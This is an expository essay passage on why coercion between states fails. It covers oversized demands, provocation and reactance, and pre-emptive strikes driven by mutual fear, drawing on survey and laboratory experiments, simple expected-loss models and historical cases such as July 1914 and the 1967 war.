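A simpler explanation for some of these refusals is that the coercer asked for too much. Saddam would have had little reason to accept Bush's final ultimatum even if he had trusted it, because it required him to give up power. In the compliance condition, a larger demand raises *d*, while a doubtful promise raises *q*. The coercer has to ask for less if *d* is the problem, but if *q* is the problem, it can keep the same demand and make its promise more credible.

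Libya's record contains examples of both problems. Until 1998 the United States aimed to remove Qaddafi, and no bargain was possible while it did. Afterwards it still wanted Libya to give up its weapons programmes, and Libya refused for five more years, until the assurances improved. In other cases the two problems are harder to tell apart, because a modest demand is a sign that the coercer's aims are limited. Finland, for example, might have trusted Stalin more if he had asked for less.

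Stronger coercers fail more often, perhaps because targets trust them less, because they misjudge how much the target would lose by yielding, or because they demand more. We cannot separate these explanations using historical success rates, but the survey experiment offers a clue. In it, China made the same demand whether it was the stronger or the weaker side, and respondents were less willing to resist when it was stronger. If governments behave the same way, the size of the demand probably explains more of the strong coercers' failures than distrust does.

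## Provocation: threats that strengthen the will to resist

In 1797 French agents told American diplomats that France would negotiate only after the United States paid a bribe. The news enraged the American public, which rallied behind a stronger military and the slogan "Millions for defense but not one cent for tribute". The size of the demand cannot explain this reaction, because anyone repeating the slogan accepted that refusing would cost more than paying. Dafoe and colleagues cite the episode as an example of provocation, in which a threat or harm itself increases the target's resolve or its wish to retaliate.

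Suppose a threat provokes the target, so that giving way would mean losing *h* in pride and reputation on top of *d*, the loss from meeting the demand. Complying is then better for the target only when (*p* − *q*)*k*, the expected punishment it avoids, is greater than *d* + *h*. In the earlier example, complying avoided an expected loss of 35 and *d* was 20. If *h* is 10, the target still gives way, because *d* + *h* is only 30.

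Now the coercer doubles the punishment, which raises the expected loss from 35 to 70. If it does so quietly and *h* stays at 10, the target has even more reason to comply. If it does so publicly and insultingly and *h* rises to 60, the target refuses, although it would have yielded to the milder threat. A harsher threat backfires only if it adds more to *h* than to (*p* − *q*)*k*. Otherwise the target complies despite resenting the threat.

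### What can look like provocation

In 1807 a British warship fired on the American frigate *Chesapeake*. When one of the wounded sailors died several days later, thousands attended his burial. The attack came five years before the War of 1812, and the two countries had other quarrels, but historians often trace the war to it. When a conflict is getting worse anyway, each side takes hostile steps, and one of those steps will look like the cause of whatever follows.

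A sudden change in opinion is better evidence of provocation than a gradual one. American support for war with Japan jumped after the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, and a slowly worsening dispute cannot easily explain that jump. Yet the public may already have had this resolve. Perhaps most Americans would always have fought to stop Japan dominating Asia, but did not think it necessary until the attack.

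Americans also learned things about Japan from the attack, including that it had prepared for war while its diplomats were still negotiating. Someone who fights harder after learning that an enemy is more dangerous is responding to the information, and a convincing intelligence report might have had the same effect. Finally, people may have wanted to keep fighting so that those who had died would not have died for nothing. This sunk-cost reasoning can follow any loss, whoever caused it.

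An attacker may also want its victim to retaliate. In 1964 the Palestinian group Fatah attacked Israel and drew Israeli reprisals, which provoked Arab states into hostilities, as Fatah intended. Such an attack is provocative, but it isn't a failed attempt at coercion.

### A death over the East China Sea

Dafoe and colleagues designed a survey experiment to separate provocation from these other explanations. In February 2016 they recruited 1,761 Americans through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. All respondents read about a tense dispute in which the United States wanted to conduct military operations freely in the East China Sea and China wanted to restrict American access. The researchers then randomly assigned each respondent to read about one of four incidents or none.

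In one version, a Chinese plane shot down an American plane that China said was trespassing, killing the pilot. In two others, a Chinese plane made several dangerously close passes at an American one. In one of these, the planes nearly collided but nobody was hurt, and in the other, they collided on the third pass and the American pilot died. In the last version, an American plane on routine operations crashed in a storm, killing the pilot.

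Respondents then said how far the United States should go to assert its claims, answering separately about military force, economic costs, American military deaths and the risk of war. Because the researchers assigned the incidents at random, a worsening background conflict could not explain the differences between groups. Asking people directly what they would accept also avoids the problem that a government's actions may reveal resolve it already had.

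| Comparison | What differs | Would use force if necessary | Would accept some economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No incident and attack | China shoots down a plane and kills the pilot | 40% and 64% | 57% and 66% |
| Near-collision and collision | The planes collide and the American pilot dies | 46% and 58% | 58% and 66% |
| No incident and storm crash | A pilot dies, but China plays no part | No clear difference | No clear difference |

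The attack also raised the share willing to accept at least a low risk of war from 42 to 58 per cent, and the share willing to accept some military deaths from 27 to 38 per cent. The share who would accept any risk of war, however high, rose only from 3 to 6 per cent. The researchers also varied whether the United States was militarily stronger or weaker than China in the region, but the effect of the attack was six to ten times as large as the effect of this difference.

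The attack also made respondents more likely to think China planned to expand its military presence, so some of them may have been reacting to what they had learned about China. The comparison between the collision and the near-collision is meant to rule out this explanation, because the Chinese pilot flies just as recklessly in both and whether anyone dies seems to depend on luck. Respondents in the two groups held similar views of China's strength and plans, yet support for using force was 12 points higher after the collision.

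That is half the 24-point effect of the attack. The other half may reflect new information about China, but it may also arise because shooting down a plane is a graver affront than flying into one. Respondents' willingness to accept deaths or a risk of war also rose after the collision, but by so little that chance could account for it.

The storm crash tests sunk-cost reasoning because the United States lost a pilot and a plane in the same part of the world and for the same general purpose. If people had simply wanted to avoid wasting a life already lost, the crash should have made them more determined, but it had no clear effect on any of the four measures.

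Dafoe and colleagues attribute provocation to concern for reputation and honour. They asked respondents how much various considerations had mattered to them. Punishing China and honouring the dead pilot mattered much more after the attack and the collision, and the risks of war mattered less. The evidence for reputation was weaker. There was some sign that the attack made respondents think American reputation was at stake, but the collision did not do so on the combined measure. The experiment is therefore better evidence that respondents wanted to punish China than that they were making a calculation about future opponents. Overall, though, respondents put avoiding a deadly conflict first and punishing China last.

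The respondents were not a representative sample, although pilot studies, including one in China, gave similar results. The comparisons are also slightly imperfect, because a reader could infer that the Chinese pilot who collided had taken greater risks than the one who narrowly missed.

A more important limit is that China never says, in any version of the experiment, what it will do if the American flights continue. The experiment therefore shows that harm suffered during a dispute can strengthen resolve, but it does not test a demand backed by a threat of future harm. Respondents also answered within minutes of reading about a single death, whereas the casualty research described earlier found that support for a military mission tends to fall as deaths mount. Both findings could be true if an opponent's first attack angers the public and the losses of a long campaign weaken its resolve,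 but Dafoe and colleagues do not show when one effect outweighs the other.

### Resisting in order to stay free to choose

An explicit threat may provoke people even if it has not yet harmed them, because whoever makes it is telling them what to do. The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed in 1966 that people who feel they are losing a freedom become motivated to restore it, a state he called reactance. A teenager who had no plans for the evening, for example, may badly want to go out once a parent forbids it. *Understanding Psychological Reactance* (Steindl, Jonas and colleagues, 2015) reviews the many studies that followed Brehm's proposal. In *The Psychology of Coercion Failure*, Kathleen Powers and Dan Altman (2023) argue that coercion can fail because reactance leads targets to resist threats.

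Reactance differs from a concern for reputation because it needs no audience. A government that worries about its reputation can give in to a secret demand without harm, provided the coercer keeps the secret and makes no further demands. A leader who feels reactance will resent even a secret demand. Making the demand privately protects the target's reputation, while letting the target choose how to comply might reduce reactance.

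Much of the evidence on reactance comes from health advice, where researchers can change the wording of a message while keeping its content the same. Dario Krpan, a behavioural scientist at the London School of Economics, says one of the field's most robust findings is that commands such as "must" produce more reactance than wording that leaves people a choice, such as "may". The strength of the reaction should also depend on what is at stake. Schumpe (2024) describes later versions of the theory in which motivation depends on how much people value a goal and how hard it is to act on it.

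Feeling reactance does not always lead people to refuse. *Rather than inducing psychological reactance, requiring vaccination strengthens intentions to vaccinate* reports a survey and three experiments in the United States that compared requiring a vaccine with leaving people free to choose. The requirement made people more willing to be vaccinated, including those who were especially prone to reactance. A research synthesis covered in PsyPost's *forceful language makes people resist health advice* found that the effects of forceful health messages varied widely between experiments, and that context and the particular combination of words mattered more than the number of forceful terms.

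These results fit the same inequality as the threats between states. A requirement gives people a practical reason to comply but may also irritate them, and in the vaccine studies the practical reason had the larger effect. A foreign rival's demand may irritate people more, because they do not accept the rival's right to give orders and may have to give up something they value. The health studies therefore make reactance a plausible cause of resistance to threats, but we cannot infer from them how large its effect is in a crisis between states.

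### Threats in the laboratory

In 1960 the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Robert Krauss had pairs of people play out a conflict instead of just imagining one, as survey respondents do. Each player ran a trucking company, Acme or Bolt, and earned more the faster their truck reached its destination. The shortest route for both included the same one-lane stretch of road, which they approached from opposite ends. Each player could avoid the other truck by taking a longer route, but would lose money. Both could do well by taking turns on the one-lane stretch.

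Deutsch and Krauss gave one or both players in some pairs a gate across the main road. According to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, when only Acme had a gate, Acme could close it when Bolt tried to pass, force Bolt to back up, and then reopen it and drive through. Over 20 trips, pairs with no gates earned about $2 between them, pairs in which only Acme had a gate lost about $4, and pairs in which both players had one lost almost $9.

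Even the players who controlled the gates did worse with them. Acme made a profit of $1.22 when neither side had a gate and lost $1.19 when it alone had one. Bolt, the weaker player, lost $2.87 when only Acme had a gate and $4.69 when Bolt also had one and could hit back.

*The Face of Bargaining* (1961) reports the same ordering from a two-person bargaining game and also tests the effect of communication. Letting the players talk made no difference. Requiring them to talk improved the results, but only when just one player could make threats. The paper relates these findings to people's need to maintain "face", or avoid looking weak in front of others.

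The losses could also have happened without pride. Closing a gate held up the trucks, and every second cost money, so even calm players could have lost money if each tried to gain an advantage. The game measured the players' earnings but did not directly measure their resolve. It shows that the power to harm can make both sides poorer, including the one that has it, and provocation is one way this can happen.

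Experiments on counter-punishment measure retaliation more directly. In a typical game, each member of a group decides how much money to put into a common fund that benefits everyone. People are tempted to contribute nothing and still share in the proceeds. Earlier experiments showed that contributions rise when players can pay to fine these free riders. The economist Nikos Nikiforakis (2008) also let the fined players pay to fine whoever had punished them, and they did so after about a quarter of the punishments. Players then became less willing to punish free riders, cooperation broke down, and the groups earned less than groups in which nobody could punish anyone.

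Nikiforakis concluded that players who retaliated did so partly to return the harm and partly for strategic reasons. The strategy made sense, because the prospect of retaliation did discourage punishment. The stakes were small, and a fine imposed by another player is different from a government's ultimatum. But many players chose to retaliate even though it could cost them money.

### Why resisting can be rational

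A target may resist even when it would lose less by giving way, in order to avoid later disputes. In Sechser's model, a weak target fights so that the same coercer won't learn it is weak. Other states may also be watching. A state might lose 10 by giving way in a dispute and 25 by fighting over it. If nothing else were at stake, it should give way. But if doing so would encourage four other states to make similar demands, and it would have to concede each time, it would lose 50 in all. It would lose less by fighting now, provided that this discouraged the others. If it expected only one more demand, it would lose 20 by conceding twice and should still give way.

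This reasoning holds only if future disputes matter enough, and if onlookers can tell that the target backed down and believe that behaviour in one dispute predicts behaviour in another. A government facing many possible challengers has more to gain from resisting than one facing a single, unusual demand.

Leaders often argue that giving in would lead to worse later. Woodrow Wilson argued before the United States entered the First World War that if it accepted "a single abatement of right", many other humiliations would follow. After Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982, Margaret Thatcher told Parliament to weigh the consequences of acting against those Britain would one day face if aggression succeeded. Such statements are weak evidence of the speakers' motives, since a leader who is simply angry also has reason to give a respectable argument for fighting.

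Honour can produce the same behaviour without any calculation. A person with a strong sense of honour resists an insult because yielding would be shameful, even if nobody will ever challenge him again. Dafoe and colleagues cite a study that found the principle of "a life for a life" in 57 of 60 tribes. A group known for always taking revenge can be safer, because rivals know that it will retaliate even when it has nothing left to gain. Customs of honour may therefore have spread partly because they protected the people who followed them.

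People who care about honour can also be calculating. According to the legal scholar William Miller, Icelandic Vikings kept a running account, even during battle, of the damage they inflicted and suffered, so that they would not owe too much compensation. President Andrew Jackson was famous for his temper, but a friend and biographer thought he knew when to get angry and used his anger to serve his purposes. Dafoe and colleagues conclude that researchers probably cannot yet separate the strategic motives from the emotional and cultural ones.

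### Whether leaders react as citizens do

Most experiments on provocation have tested ordinary people, but governments decide whether to fight. Leaders have more experience and better information than ordinary people, and they bear responsibility for the consequences. They might control their anger better, or they might care more about their country's reputation, which is tied to their own.

The political scientist Joshua Kertzer examined this objection in *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022) by pooling 162 pairs of results from experiments run on both political elites and ordinary citizens. He concluded that scholars exaggerate how differently the two groups make decisions, which makes surveys of citizens harder to dismiss. But politicians who answer a questionnaire are not risking a war either, and the experiments covered many subjects besides threats.

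In *Tying The Adversary's Hands*, Cho (2018) proposes that provocative words and military actions raise an opponent's resolve through anger and concern for honour. He tests the theory on individuals with a survey experiment, then uses Chinese sources to argue that provocation contributed to China's war with India in 1962 and its border conflict with the Soviet Union in 1969. The historical cases involve real decisions to fight, but it is hard to isolate one motive when leaders also feared for their territory.

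The 1969 conflict also shows that provocation has limits. However angry Chinese leaders were, they returned to talks after the Soviet Union hinted at an attack on their nuclear sites, and the hints may have brought them back.

Leaders expect their opponents to be provoked. During the Cuban missile crisis, the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, preferred a blockade to an air strike partly because a sudden attack might provoke a Soviet response that led to general war. Some leaders have also counted on provocation on their own side. In 1910 the French general Ferdinand Foch was asked for the smallest British force that would be of practical help. He replied that he wanted a single British soldier, and would make sure he was killed.

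President Kennedy's conduct in the same crisis suggests that a leader can resist the urge to retaliate. When Soviet forces shot down an American plane over Cuba and killed its pilot, he said they had "fired the first shot". His military commanders pressed him to strike back, but he offered Nikita Khrushchev a deal, which Khrushchev accepted. A very similar attack in the survey made far more respondents willing to use force, but in Cuba the decision lay with a president who feared nuclear war.

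An angry public may push even a calm leader to retaliate. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that citizens punish leaders who back down after a provocation, which would make restraint politically risky. Public anger also gives leaders who want war a reason to manufacture an incident. In 1788 the king of Sweden staged a Russian attack on the town of Puumala, and the Swedish parliament then agreed to support a war against Russia. The Soviet Union shelled its own village of Mainila in November 1939, days before the Red Army attacked Finland. In 1870 Otto von Bismarck edited a report of a conversation between the Prussian king and the French ambassador to make it sound insulting, and France declared war.

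In the Swedish and Soviet cases, the supposed victim had already chosen to fight, so provocation did not create its leaders' resolve. Bismarck's edited report is better evidence because France, the target of the insult, declared war. Even so, France and Prussia had a serious rivalry that might have led to war without the report. The cases support the modest claim that leaders can be provoked, or pushed by a provoked public, but have more freedom to hold back than a survey of citizens would suggest.

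### When threats provoke least

Threats and insults often pass without war. In 2017 President Trump threatened North Korea with "fire and fury" and mocked its leader, Kim Jong-un. Kim called Trump a "dotard" and promised a severe response. In a poll that October, 84 per cent of Americans thought Trump was really willing to use military force. Neither side attacked. In 2001 an American and a Chinese military plane collided near Hainan Island, much as in the survey, except that the Chinese pilot died. The two countries settled the matter without fighting.

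Dafoe and colleagues conclude from their review of past crises that an incident tends to provoke more when it is public, explicit, deliberate, disrespectful or deadly, and when nobody apologizes. This would help explain why governments so often make their first demands privately and in indirect language. A target that gives way in private risks less damage to its reputation, and its leaders can present the concession to their own public as a free choice. In the earlier example, a private threat could keep *h* at 10 while the public one raised it to 60.

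Making a threat privately can weaken it, because a coercer can abandon a private threat more easily than a public one that binds it to act, and the target knows this. If the target therefore thinks punishment less likely, *p* falls. Suppose *p* drops from 0.8 to 0.6, while the punishment is still 100 and *q* is still 0.1. Complying now avoids an expected loss of 50 rather than 70, which is still more than the 30 the target loses by giving way in private. Privacy would make the threat fail only if *p* fell below 0.4.

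A coercer can also reduce the provocation after harm has occurred. Apologies helped to reduce tension after Russian warships fired on British fishing boats at the Dogger Bank in 1904, and after NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. An apology lets the victim save face, because it no longer has to retaliate to show that it rejects how it was treated. But governments that apologize usually want to avoid a war, so they may also be taking other steps to calm the dispute. Apologies suit accidents better than threats, because a target has little reason to believe an apology for a deliberate threat if the coercer keeps the demand in place.

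## Pre-emption: striking first for fear of being struck

A target may attack out of fear, even when it has no insult to avenge. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether fear of each other's fear could lead two rational players into a war that neither wanted. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) illustrates the problem with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think that the householder is about to shoot, the householder may suspect that the burglar thinks so, and either may fire in self-defence.

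### When striking first pays

Suppose a state would lose nothing if peace lasted. It would lose *a* by striking a rival that would otherwise have waited, *b* if both sides struck, and *c* if it waited and the rival struck. Let *p* now stand for the chance that the rival will strike. The state's expected loss is (1 − *p*)*a* + *pb* if it strikes and *pc* if it waits, so striking is better when

*p* > *a* / (*a* + *c* − *b*).

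The difference *c* − *b* is the first-strike advantage, or how much better off a side is in a war if it strikes first than if it waits for its rival to strike. The larger this advantage, the less certain a state has to be of an attack for striking first to be the better option.

If *a* is 20, *b* is 60 and *c* is 100, the threshold is 20/60, or one third. When the state sees a 20 per cent chance of attack, it expects to lose 28 by striking and 20 by waiting, so it waits. A threat that raises the chance to 40 per cent changes those losses to 36 and 40, so the state strikes. If *b* is 90 instead, striking first only slightly reduces the damage from a war. The threshold rises to two thirds, and the state still waits after the same threat.

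A threatened state can usually also comply. If it would lose 25 by complying and then be safe, complying would be better than striking and losing 36. But if it still faced a 20 per cent chance of attack after complying, its expected loss would be 25 + 0.2 × 100 = 45, and it would strike. A frightened target that doubts it will be safe if it complies may therefore attack, whereas a less frightened one would only refuse.

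Schelling expresses the same condition as odds. The odds of an enemy attack must exceed the loss from attacking by mistake divided by the loss from mistakenly failing to attack, here 20 divided by 40, or one to two. He then gives each side a known chance of attacking irrationally or by accident, to see whether fear increases the chance of attack. With his payoffs the threshold is one half. If each side has a 20 per cent chance of attacking irrationally, both know that this is too low to justify a strike, so fear does not make an attack more likely. If one side's chance is 80 per cent, the other attacks in self-defence, and the first, expecting this, attacks too. Between two calculating players who know these chances, fear either has no effect or makes war certain.

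A gradual spiral needs a further cause, and Schelling suggests two possibilities. The first is nervousness. The householder's hand shakes, the burglar sees it and grows more frightened, and each becomes a little more likely to shoot. The second is an imperfect warning system, which can miss a real bomber or mistake a seagull for one. A government that thinks an attack has become more likely will order its forces to react to weaker evidence. That makes a false alarm more likely, so the rival has more to fear and may start reacting to weaker evidence too. A threat can start this process even if both governments would rather wait.

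Schelling also found that a state may gain by weakening its own ability to attack by surprise. Its rival then has less reason to strike first, because it knows the state has little to gain from doing so. He compares the two sides to distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on the same vault. If one partner cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy him one.

### How fear spreads

States seldom know how much a rival would lose by attacking. In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) showed that this uncertainty can produce the multiplier Schelling was looking for, even if both sides are almost certainly peaceful.

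In a version of their argument that uses the strike condition, each side knows its own *a* but knows only that the rival's *a* is equally likely to lie anywhere between −5 and 95. A rival with a negative *a* would gain by attacking even a peaceful neighbour, so there is a 5 per cent chance that it will attack whatever happens. If the first-strike advantage is 40, this risk is enough to make a side with an *a* below about 2 strike in self-defence. That raises the chance of attack to 7 per cent, which frightens sides with a slightly higher *a* into striking too, and so on.

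| Round of reasoning | Chance of attack if the first-strike advantage is 40 | Chance of attack if it is 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 7% | 10% |
| 3 | 8% | 15% |
| 4 | 9% | 21% |
| 5 | 9% | 28% |
| 6 | 9% | 40% |
| 7 | 9% | 66% |
| 8 | 9% | 100% |

With an advantage of 40, the fear stops spreading after reaching about 9 per cent of sides. It spreads to everyone when the advantage is 90, including sides that would lose 95 by attacking a neighbour that meant no harm. The shift from limited to universal fear occurs at an advantage of about 60.

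Even the calmer case carries some risk. If some event convinced both sides that the chance of attack was 60 per cent, their estimates would rise to 65, 79 and then 100 per cent over the next rounds. The tipping point is about 56 per cent. An ultimatum or a mobilization that both sides take as a sign of coming war could therefore start an attack that neither would have launched the week before, even though war would be just as damaging as before.

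Baliga and Sjöström's own model concerns arms races. Each government privately knows what new weapons would cost it, and would lose more than that if only the other side armed. Suppose that loss is 100 and costs vary evenly from 0 to 80. A government with a cost of 40 knows that half of its possible rivals have lower costs. If it expects all of those to arm, it expects to lose 0.5 × 100 = 50 by staying unarmed, so it arms too. The same reasoning applies at every cost level, so everyone arms, however rare the truly aggressive governments are. But if only a tenth of possible rivals had costs below 40, the government would expect to lose 10 by staying unarmed, which is less than the cost of arming, so fear of those rivals would not lead it to arm.

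The spread depends on mutual uncertainty. Baliga and Sjöström show that the unravelling need not start if both sides know what one of them wants. Real governments also do not reason through eight rounds of what the other side thinks, and one that stops after two or three would reach a much lower figure. The model shows that fear alone could be enough for war, but not how often it has been enough.

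### When firmness deters and when it frightens

Governments often prepare for war only to protect themselves, but their rivals may be unable to tell. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) argues that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. A householder can put bars on his windows without threatening anyone but burglars. Before the First World War, however, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, and any navy able to do that could also seize Germany's colonies and cut off its trade. When Germany built its own fleet, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, complained that it exposed Britain to conquest, while no British naval victory could bring Britain nearer to Berlin.

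The dilemma is worst for states that cannot survive a mistake. Jervis uses Rousseau's story of a stag hunt, in which the hunters will eat well if everyone stays at his post, but any of them may leave to chase a rabbit. A hunter who will starve if he goes home with nothing may take the rabbit even if he trusts his companions and prefers venison. Similarly, a state that might not survive a surprise attack has reason to act at the first ambiguous sign of danger. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could wait behind the Channel until an aggressor had shown its intentions. Austria, with strong neighbours on several sides, could not wait, so it interfered in their affairs and alarmed them.

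Whether to be firm with a hostile rival depends on why it is hostile. Baliga and Sjöström describe two schools of thought during the Cold War. One blamed wars on mutual distrust and recommended reassuring the Soviet Union, while the other blamed undeterred aggressors and recommended toughness.

Both can be right, because firmness can change two terms in the strike condition. It raises *a*, the rival's loss from attacking, and may also raise *p*, the rival's estimate that it is about to be attacked. Suppose the first-strike advantage is 40. An aggressive rival with an *a* of −5 is certain to attack. Building fortifications raises its *a* to 15 and gives it a threshold of 27 per cent, so it does not attack if its *p* stays at 10 per cent. A rival that is merely frightened might have an *a* of 20 and a threshold of 33 per cent. Moving bombers close to its border may do little to *a* but raise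 *p* from 10 to 40 per cent, and then the rival attacks.

Baliga and Sjöström (2019), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, reach a similar conclusion from a bargaining model. One side's toughness makes the other side tougher when conflict does little harm and moving first brings a large advantage. Otherwise it makes the other side more cautious. For example, when *b* is larger than *c*, fighting back harms a state more than absorbing the blow, so a peaceful state gains nothing by striking first, however sure it is that an attack is coming.

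Jervis also argued that wars become more likely when technology and geography favour attackers over defenders. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, Fearon (1997) notes that the basic idea was not new but ranks Jervis's article among the most influential on international relations of the previous 25 years.

A frightened target can also respond less drastically, by arming or looking for allies. The political scientist Robert Trager's 2010 article *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* argues that a threat serves partly as a warning that the coercer may fight, so the target prepares. The coercer can then face a stronger opponent than if it had kept quiet. Trager argues that this danger also makes threats more believable, even when diplomats deliver them in private, because a government that cared little about the issue would not risk turning a neighbour into an armed enemy over it.

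Tough talk has a similar effect in Baliga and Sjöström's arms race model when the two governments can exchange messages. In the outcome they study, most governments send a friendly message, and two friendly messages usually lead to peace. If one side sends a hostile message and the other a friendly one, both arm. Some governments still send the hostile message because they are fairly willing to arm and want, more than other governments do, to know what their rival will do. The most aggressive governments send the friendly message to catch their rivals unarmed. Baliga and Sjöström cite Hitler's 1935 naval agreement with Britain as an example.

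If aggressive governments are rare enough, talking cuts the chance of an arms race from certainty to almost zero. But Baliga and Sjöström warn that this result does not apply to the outbreak of war when striking first is so advantageous that a side would attack even an opponent it expected to wait.

### First strikes in the laboratory

In 2013 the psychologists Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi tested whether people attack out of fear when they have nothing to gain by it. They gave each of two players 1,500 yen and a button. If neither player pressed within 60 seconds, both kept their money. The first to press lost 100 yen, but the other lost 1,000 and could no longer retaliate.

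Almost half of the players pressed the button, according to *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017), which describes the experiment and repeats it with different sums. When only one player had a working button, one player in 26 pressed it. Spiteful players would have had as much reason to press in that version, so the difference is strong evidence that most of those who pressed in the other version did so from fear.

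Here *a* is 100 and *c* is 1,000. If both players press, each has about an even chance of being first, so *b* is about 550. The strike condition therefore implies that pressing pays if the chance that the other player will press is above 100/550, or 18 per cent. Almost half of the players pressed, so the frightened players were right to press, and the trusting ones lost more on average. The same calculation applies to two later experiments.

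| Experiment | Loss to the first player to press | Loss to the other player | Chance of attack above which pressing pays | Share who pressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simunovic and colleagues | 100 yen | 1,000 yen | 18% | Almost half |
| *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* | 100 yen | 500 yen | 33% | 19% |
| Mifune and colleagues | 100 yen | 400 yen | 40% | About 40% |

In the second experiment, fewer players attacked than in the first, as the condition would predict, and those who waited did better. But in *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict* (Mifune, Hizen and colleagues, 2016), about 40 per cent of players attacked even though the first-strike advantage was smaller still. The payoffs matter less than what players expect of each other, and those expectations can differ between groups of students.

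Mifune and colleagues also had groups of three play against one person. They expected the lone player to be more frightened, but the groups attacked about twice as often as single players facing each other. The researchers suggest that the groups may have imagined the lone player would be too scared to wait. People facing a group attacked no more often than people facing another individual, so if that explanation is right, the groups were reacting to a fear that the lone players did not act on.

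Belonging to different groups did not by itself cause attacks. Simunovic and colleagues divided players by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky, and 32 per cent attacked someone from the other group, compared with 29 per cent who attacked someone from their own. The difference could be due to chance.

Nationality sometimes mattered more. In *War or Peace?* (Jing, Gries and colleagues, 2017), American, Chinese and Japanese students played against one another. Chinese students attacked Japanese players 20 percentage points more often than they attacked other Chinese, and Japanese students attacked Chinese players 25 points more often than they attacked other Japanese. American students attacked all three nationalities at about the same rate. In every country, students who expected an attack were more likely to launch one.

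Jing and colleagues then offered the attackers a second button, which cost both players the same small sum and protected the one who pressed it. More than half of the attackers in each country switched to it. Those who switched had wanted safety and preferred to get it without ruining the other player. In a second study, Americans who watched a television interview presenting economic ties with China as harmful attacked Chinese players more often, while those who watched a favourable one attacked less often.

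In *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, Abbink and de Haan (2014) had pairs of players earn money over many rounds. In any round, a player could "deactivate" the other, wiping out their earnings and sharply reducing what they could earn later. By varying the rules, the researchers separated spite from the fear of spite. They found no sign of pure spite, but players strongly feared it. Trust reduced hostility.

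Nobody made a threat in these games, so they show that fear leads to first strikes but not how much fear a threat creates. The players also could not talk, and the first strike completely disarmed the victim, which few real attacks come close to doing. If an opponent can still hit back after a surprise attack, *b* is much closer to *c*.

### July 1914

The First World War is the best-known example of a war of mutual fear. Jervis argued in 1976 that each continental power believed striking first would bring a major military advantage, so even a country content with the existing order felt great pressure to attack.

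Some of the evidence from July 1914 fits the pre-emption explanation. On 29 July, the day after Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia, the German ambassador told the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, that if Russia went on mobilizing, Germany would have to mobilize too, and that a European war would then be hard to prevent. Germany meant the warning to stop Russia. Sazonov concluded that war was probably unavoidable and joined the generals in pressing for full mobilization, because Russia's army took longer than Germany's to assemble and would be at a disadvantage if it started late. The tsar ordered it on 30 July. Germany demanded that Russia stop within twelve hours, and declared war on 1 August.

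The warning of 29 July is close to a pure case of a threat that raised the target's estimate of *p*. But Sazonov was also alarmed to learn that day that Austria-Hungary had begun to shell Belgrade, and that news alone might have been enough to persuade him.

Other evidence fits less well, because it suggests that leaders did not think a day's delay could lose the war. Russia's mobilization was not an attack, and the tsar promised the Kaiser that his troops would do nothing provocative while talks continued. France kept its troops ten kilometres back from the German border, accepting a military disadvantage to avoid looking like the aggressor. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, delayed German mobilization so that Russia would appear responsible.

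The German war plan was the main exception. It required Germany to seize the Belgian fortress city of Liège by surprise within days of mobilizing, and to defeat France before Russia was ready, so once Germany mobilized it had to attack. This gave German generals a reason to hurry in the last days of July, but it does not explain why German leaders had accepted the risk of war weeks earlier, when their motive was preventive.

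### June 1967

Israel's attack on Egypt on 5 June 1967 is a better example of pre-emption, although Egypt's first moves were also meant to deter. In May the Soviet Union falsely told Egypt that Israel was massing troops to attack Syria. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, sent his army into the Sinai as a warning to Israel, told United Nations peacekeepers to leave, and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. On 26 May he said that if war came, Egypt's aim would be to destroy Israel. Four days later he signed a defence pact with Jordan.

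Striking first offered an unusually large advantage. Both air forces kept their aircraft on open airfields, where a surprise raid could destroy them, and whichever side controlled the air would have a great advantage over armies in the desert. Israel was also so small that its leaders feared it could not recover from an Egyptian first strike.

It is less clear that Israeli leaders expected Egypt to attack. American officials told them that Egypt was not about to attack and that Israel would win no matter who struck first. Menachem Begin, who had been in the Israeli cabinet, said in 1982 that the Egyptian troop concentrations did not prove that Nasser was about to attack.

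The strike condition suggests why Israel might have attacked even if its leaders put *p* fairly low. The condition measures losses against a peace that does no harm, but waiting was harming Israel. It had called up its reserves, which took much of the workforce out of the economy, and the straits stayed closed. If each week of waiting did almost as much harm as a successful war, *a* was close to zero and even a small chance of attack would have justified striking. If *a* had fallen below zero, Israel would have had reason to attack a rival it knew to be peaceful. That is one reason scholars still disagree about whether to call the war pre-emptive.

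Egypt had the same incentive to strike first but chose to wait. On 2 June Nasser told his commanders to expect an Israeli attack within days. His air force commander warned that absorbing the first blow could be crippling, but Nasser did not want Egypt to lose foreign sympathy by starting the war.

### Why such wars are rare

In his 1995 article *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth*, the political scientist Dan Reiter counted three pre-emptive wars among the 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and the Arab-Israeli war of 1967. Each has other plausible causes, so the true number may be lower.

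*Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* gives a much higher figure. Of 79 major wars between states since Napoleon, it classes between 19 and 33 per cent as pre-emptive or preventive, with a best estimate of 29 per cent. Both findings can be correct, because the higher figure also includes wars that states fought for fear of becoming weaker later. The range is wide because the count depends heavily on the rules used to judge leaders' motives.

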